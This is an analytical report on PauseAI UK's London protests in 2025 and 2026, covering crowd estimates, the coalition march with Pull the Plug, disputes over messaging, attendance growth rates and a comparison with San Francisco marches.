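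PauseAI UK followed the protest with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by more than 60 British politicians. A couple of months later, Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, something it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign may have influenced this decision, although Google could have had other reasons.

### February 2026: past the companies' offices

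On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and several other groups marched from OpenAI's London office past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google. The main partner was Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's present harms and for democratic control of the technology. According to Transformer, it was founded at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Another partner, Assemble, promotes citizens' assemblies.

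The march's one official demand, set out on PauseAI's event page, was that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support a pause in principle. That meant agreeing to pause if every other company did so at the same time, with independent auditors checking that companies and countries honoured a treaty. PauseAI had made much the same demand of companies in October 2023, but it was one of several and was largely overshadowed by a summit.

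The condition protects a company from falling behind its rivals, but it also lets an executive promise to stop while expecting that those rivals never will. PauseAI (2026) presented such promises as a first step towards binding international rules, and said Hassabis had already made one. In the same press release, Miller criticised the British government for promising to prioritise AI safety without passing any new law.

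London suited protests aimed at AI companies because several of them have offices within walking distance of King's Cross. Organisers could therefore choose their own date instead of waiting for a summit.

Estimates of the crowd vary:

- PauseAI counted more than 300 people.
- Transformer gives an estimated 300 at the peak, and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards.
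- Real Media's *Pull The Plug* puts it at around a couple of hundred.
- A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) describes marching with "thousands of other people".

The figures of 300 and 500 are compatible, since people came and went. "Thousands" is far outside the other estimates. Miller considered even 300 highly uncertain, because the crowd was too big to see all at once.

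PauseAI groups elsewhere do not seem to have marched in coordination with London. PauseAI had just gathered its organisers in Brussels for another PauseCon, which ended with a conference in the European Parliament. Global Action Plan, a separate organisation, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend.

### The argument over the coalition

The joint march attracted people a PauseAI protest might not have reached. Transformer's reporter met picture-book makers carrying a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", a musician who wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI, and many people worried about data centres' water use. The marchers the reporter asked had not been following the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had filled the week's AI news. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people with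 very different concerns had all concluded that AI development should slow down.

Some of those who came because of extinction risk felt that their concern got too little attention. One first-time protester, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, complained of generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies. The protester thought most of the speeches had little to do with the official demand, and found a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement insulting. They still felt broadly positive about PauseAI but would probably avoid another march run jointly with a group they disliked. Another participant said the word "techbro" set off a long debate in PauseAI UK's group chat, which opponents of the word seem to have won.

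A full-time PauseAI volunteer defended the march, arguing that it was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians, and that sharing it with people who had other worries had raised turnout without weakening the message much. The volunteer added that people who worried about losing control over their lives might come to worry about extinction too.

Another marcher made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, which objects to "AI hype" from speakers and organisers, including "doomer" talk that treated AI as a transformative technology. The two critics probably heard the same speeches and each noticed the ones they disliked. If so, the organisers could not have satisfied one critic without further annoying the other.

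The most widely shared messages did not address the disagreement. A columnist in The Spectator Australia, who mocked the marchers for holding up a bus and an ambulance, heard them chant that it was "not too late to regulate". People worried about copyright and people worried about extinction can both chant that, because it doesn't specify what the regulation should do. At the assembly after the march, people at one table reported that what they could all agree on was a right to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

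### September and November 2026: Downing Street

PauseAI UK aimed its next protests at the government. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports.

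Protesters went to the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September. IBTimes UK gives the date as Wednesday, but *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) is more likely to be right because Foot spoke to Miller at the protest. Miller told him that 10 per cent was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause, and that PauseAI's message had suddenly clicked with the public. The same day, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government needed to heed warnings from people developing the technology. She offered to work with international partners but did not mention a pause in the remarks Foot quotes.

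Neither article gives a headcount. Eastman's hostile account, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), also reports protests that month in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland. No evidence links them to the London protest or shows that PauseAI organised them.

On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI led a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that hundreds took part, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000 and says PauseAI called it its largest rally so far. The estimates could both be right, since 900 people would fit either. But Mills was writing two weeks later, in a short article about a different march, and the higher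 figure may have come from PauseAI.

The reports also differ on what the marchers wanted. Mills says they demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until there are verifiable safety measures and democratic controls. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the speakers asked the government for stricter rules, and it describes a placard with the message that it was still not too late to regulate, much like the chant in February. Neither report mentions PauseAI protests in other cities, and there is no other evidence of any.

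Pull the Plug held its own march on 5 December, this time with Extinction Rebellion. Hundreds of people followed the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. The organisers called it the March Against the Machines, a name PauseAI had used for the joint march in February. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction or a pause. The two groups may have separated because of the arguments over tone, or may have made different plans. Either way, the November crowd is easier to interpret than February's, because most marchers had presumably come for PauseAI.

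The march was still small compared with the number of new supporters. Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. If that means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty of them joined a march of 1,000 two months later. Some will have lived too far away, but signing up online also takes much less commitment than marching.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

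In his post earlier in 2026, Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled about every seven months since the group began. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 20 outside DSIT in May 2024 to about 170 by the end of February 2026, 21.5 months later. The February march drew around 300. Another 8.75 months of growth at the same rate would have brought attendance to about 710 by the November march.

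A commenter on the post doubted the trend because it rested on very few protests and the last one was a joint march. He was apparently Michaël Trazzi, who organises protests in San Francisco, since he thanked Miller for hosting a screening of Trazzi's documentary. Miller had said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers, so the commenter argued that only about 150 people should count. That gave a series of 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which did not look clearly exponential to him. His series is also questionable, because it leaves out one of the five protests he discusses and the 40 seems to refer to June 2025, for which he had just estimated a turnout of 75.

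Miller called the comments "basically valid" and said he had not meant seven months as a precise figure. His main point was that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate. He thought 150 was slightly too low for PauseAI's share, because many people had come for both groups and PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. Another marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would put PauseAI's share at 75. Miller was better placed to know, but he also had a reason to prefer the higher share.

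The doubling time depends as much on the starting point chosen as on the share chosen. The table gives the doubling time, in months, at which a crowd of 20 would have grown to the February 2026 figure.

| Starting protest, with about 20 people | Whole march (300) | Half (150) | A quarter (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| DSIT, May 2024 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
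| Parliament Square, February 2025 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Seven months is therefore possible, but so is anything from three months to more than a year. The results vary so much because turnout barely changed across the first three protests, so a later start leaves out months without growth and makes the rise look steeper. Miller regards February 2025 as an anomaly, which is a reason not to start there, but even without it, turnout did not grow between November 2023 and May 2024.

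A single doubling time hides the fact that attendance stayed at about 20 for fifteen months and then rose quickly from mid-2025, around when Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK. The timing of the rise fits his view that turnout depends heavily on the work put into organising, but the flat period before it does not fit his statement in the February press release that every protest was bigger than the last.

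The sign-ups support his estimate better. PauseAI's page for the June 2025 protest lists 100 sign-ups, and its page for the February march had 227, not counting Pull the Plug's separate list. That is a doubling time of just under seven months, but it is based on only one interval, and the June list probably included many conference visitors.

November's march strengthens the case for growth but not for any particular rate. If 1,000 people came, attendance had doubled about every five months since February's march of 300, or every three months if only half of the February crowd counts as PauseAI's. If Anadolu Ajansı's "hundreds" means 400, the doubling time from the full February crowd was 21 months. Miller had said in the spring that he wanted the next big protest to be at least twice as large as February's, which a crowd of 1,000 would have achieved but a crowd of 400 would not.

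September's events also make the trend harder to extend. Trazzi calculated that steady doubling would bring about 10,000 people to a protest by February 2029, a hundredth of the million-strong march that Miller had described as possible if an AI disaster suddenly frightened the public. Coxon's resignation was much less dramatic than such a disaster, but it brought PauseAI a rush of supporters within two weeks. If growth comes mainly in jumps like this one, growth over the next few years will depend more on the news than on the average growth rate so far.

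### London and San Francisco

Miller also claimed that London had consistently held larger AI protests than any other city since 2023. The best test of that claim in 2026 was a march in San Francisco on 21 March, when a group called Stop the AI Race went to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The group asked the companies' chief executives to commit to pausing if every other lab did the same, which was almost exactly what the London marchers had wanted three weeks before.

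*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a local television report (Campbell, 2026), put the San Francisco crowd at "dozens". The event page lists 189 people as having gone, but this probably counts registrations. The title of *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* describes the march as a national record, but London's 300 was higher. If only half of London's crowd was specifically asking for a pause, San Francisco may have had more people doing so. Registrations are a fairer comparison, and PauseAI's 227 for London was only slightly more than San Francisco's 189.

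San Francisco held another march on 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic, but there seems to be no reliable headcount for it, so London's lead is unproven for the summer. Its lead is also unproven for the first international protest day, though plausible for March.

London's coalition had put some people off with its mixed message, whereas the July march made a single, conditional demand. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he came because he admired that demand, and would have stayed away from a protest organised around a vague idea that AI is bad. But a precise demand does not necessarily bring in strangers. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* found that almost everyone at the March protest knew someone else who was going. London's broader march seems to have reached further beyond the organisers' friends, but its message was less consistent.

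Miller offered London's lead as some evidence that PauseAI UK made a difference, but added that there were "obviously a million confounders". He had named several. London has hundreds of AI safety researchers, Google DeepMind's headquarters and more PauseAI members than any other city, and he thinks the British public is unusually aware of the risks. Any of these could produce bigger protests without better organising. The San Francisco march in March is some indirect evidence that organisers can make a difference. The marchers had mostly skipped earlier protests there, including PauseAI's, so a different organiser, name or moment could bring out a much larger crowd in the same city.
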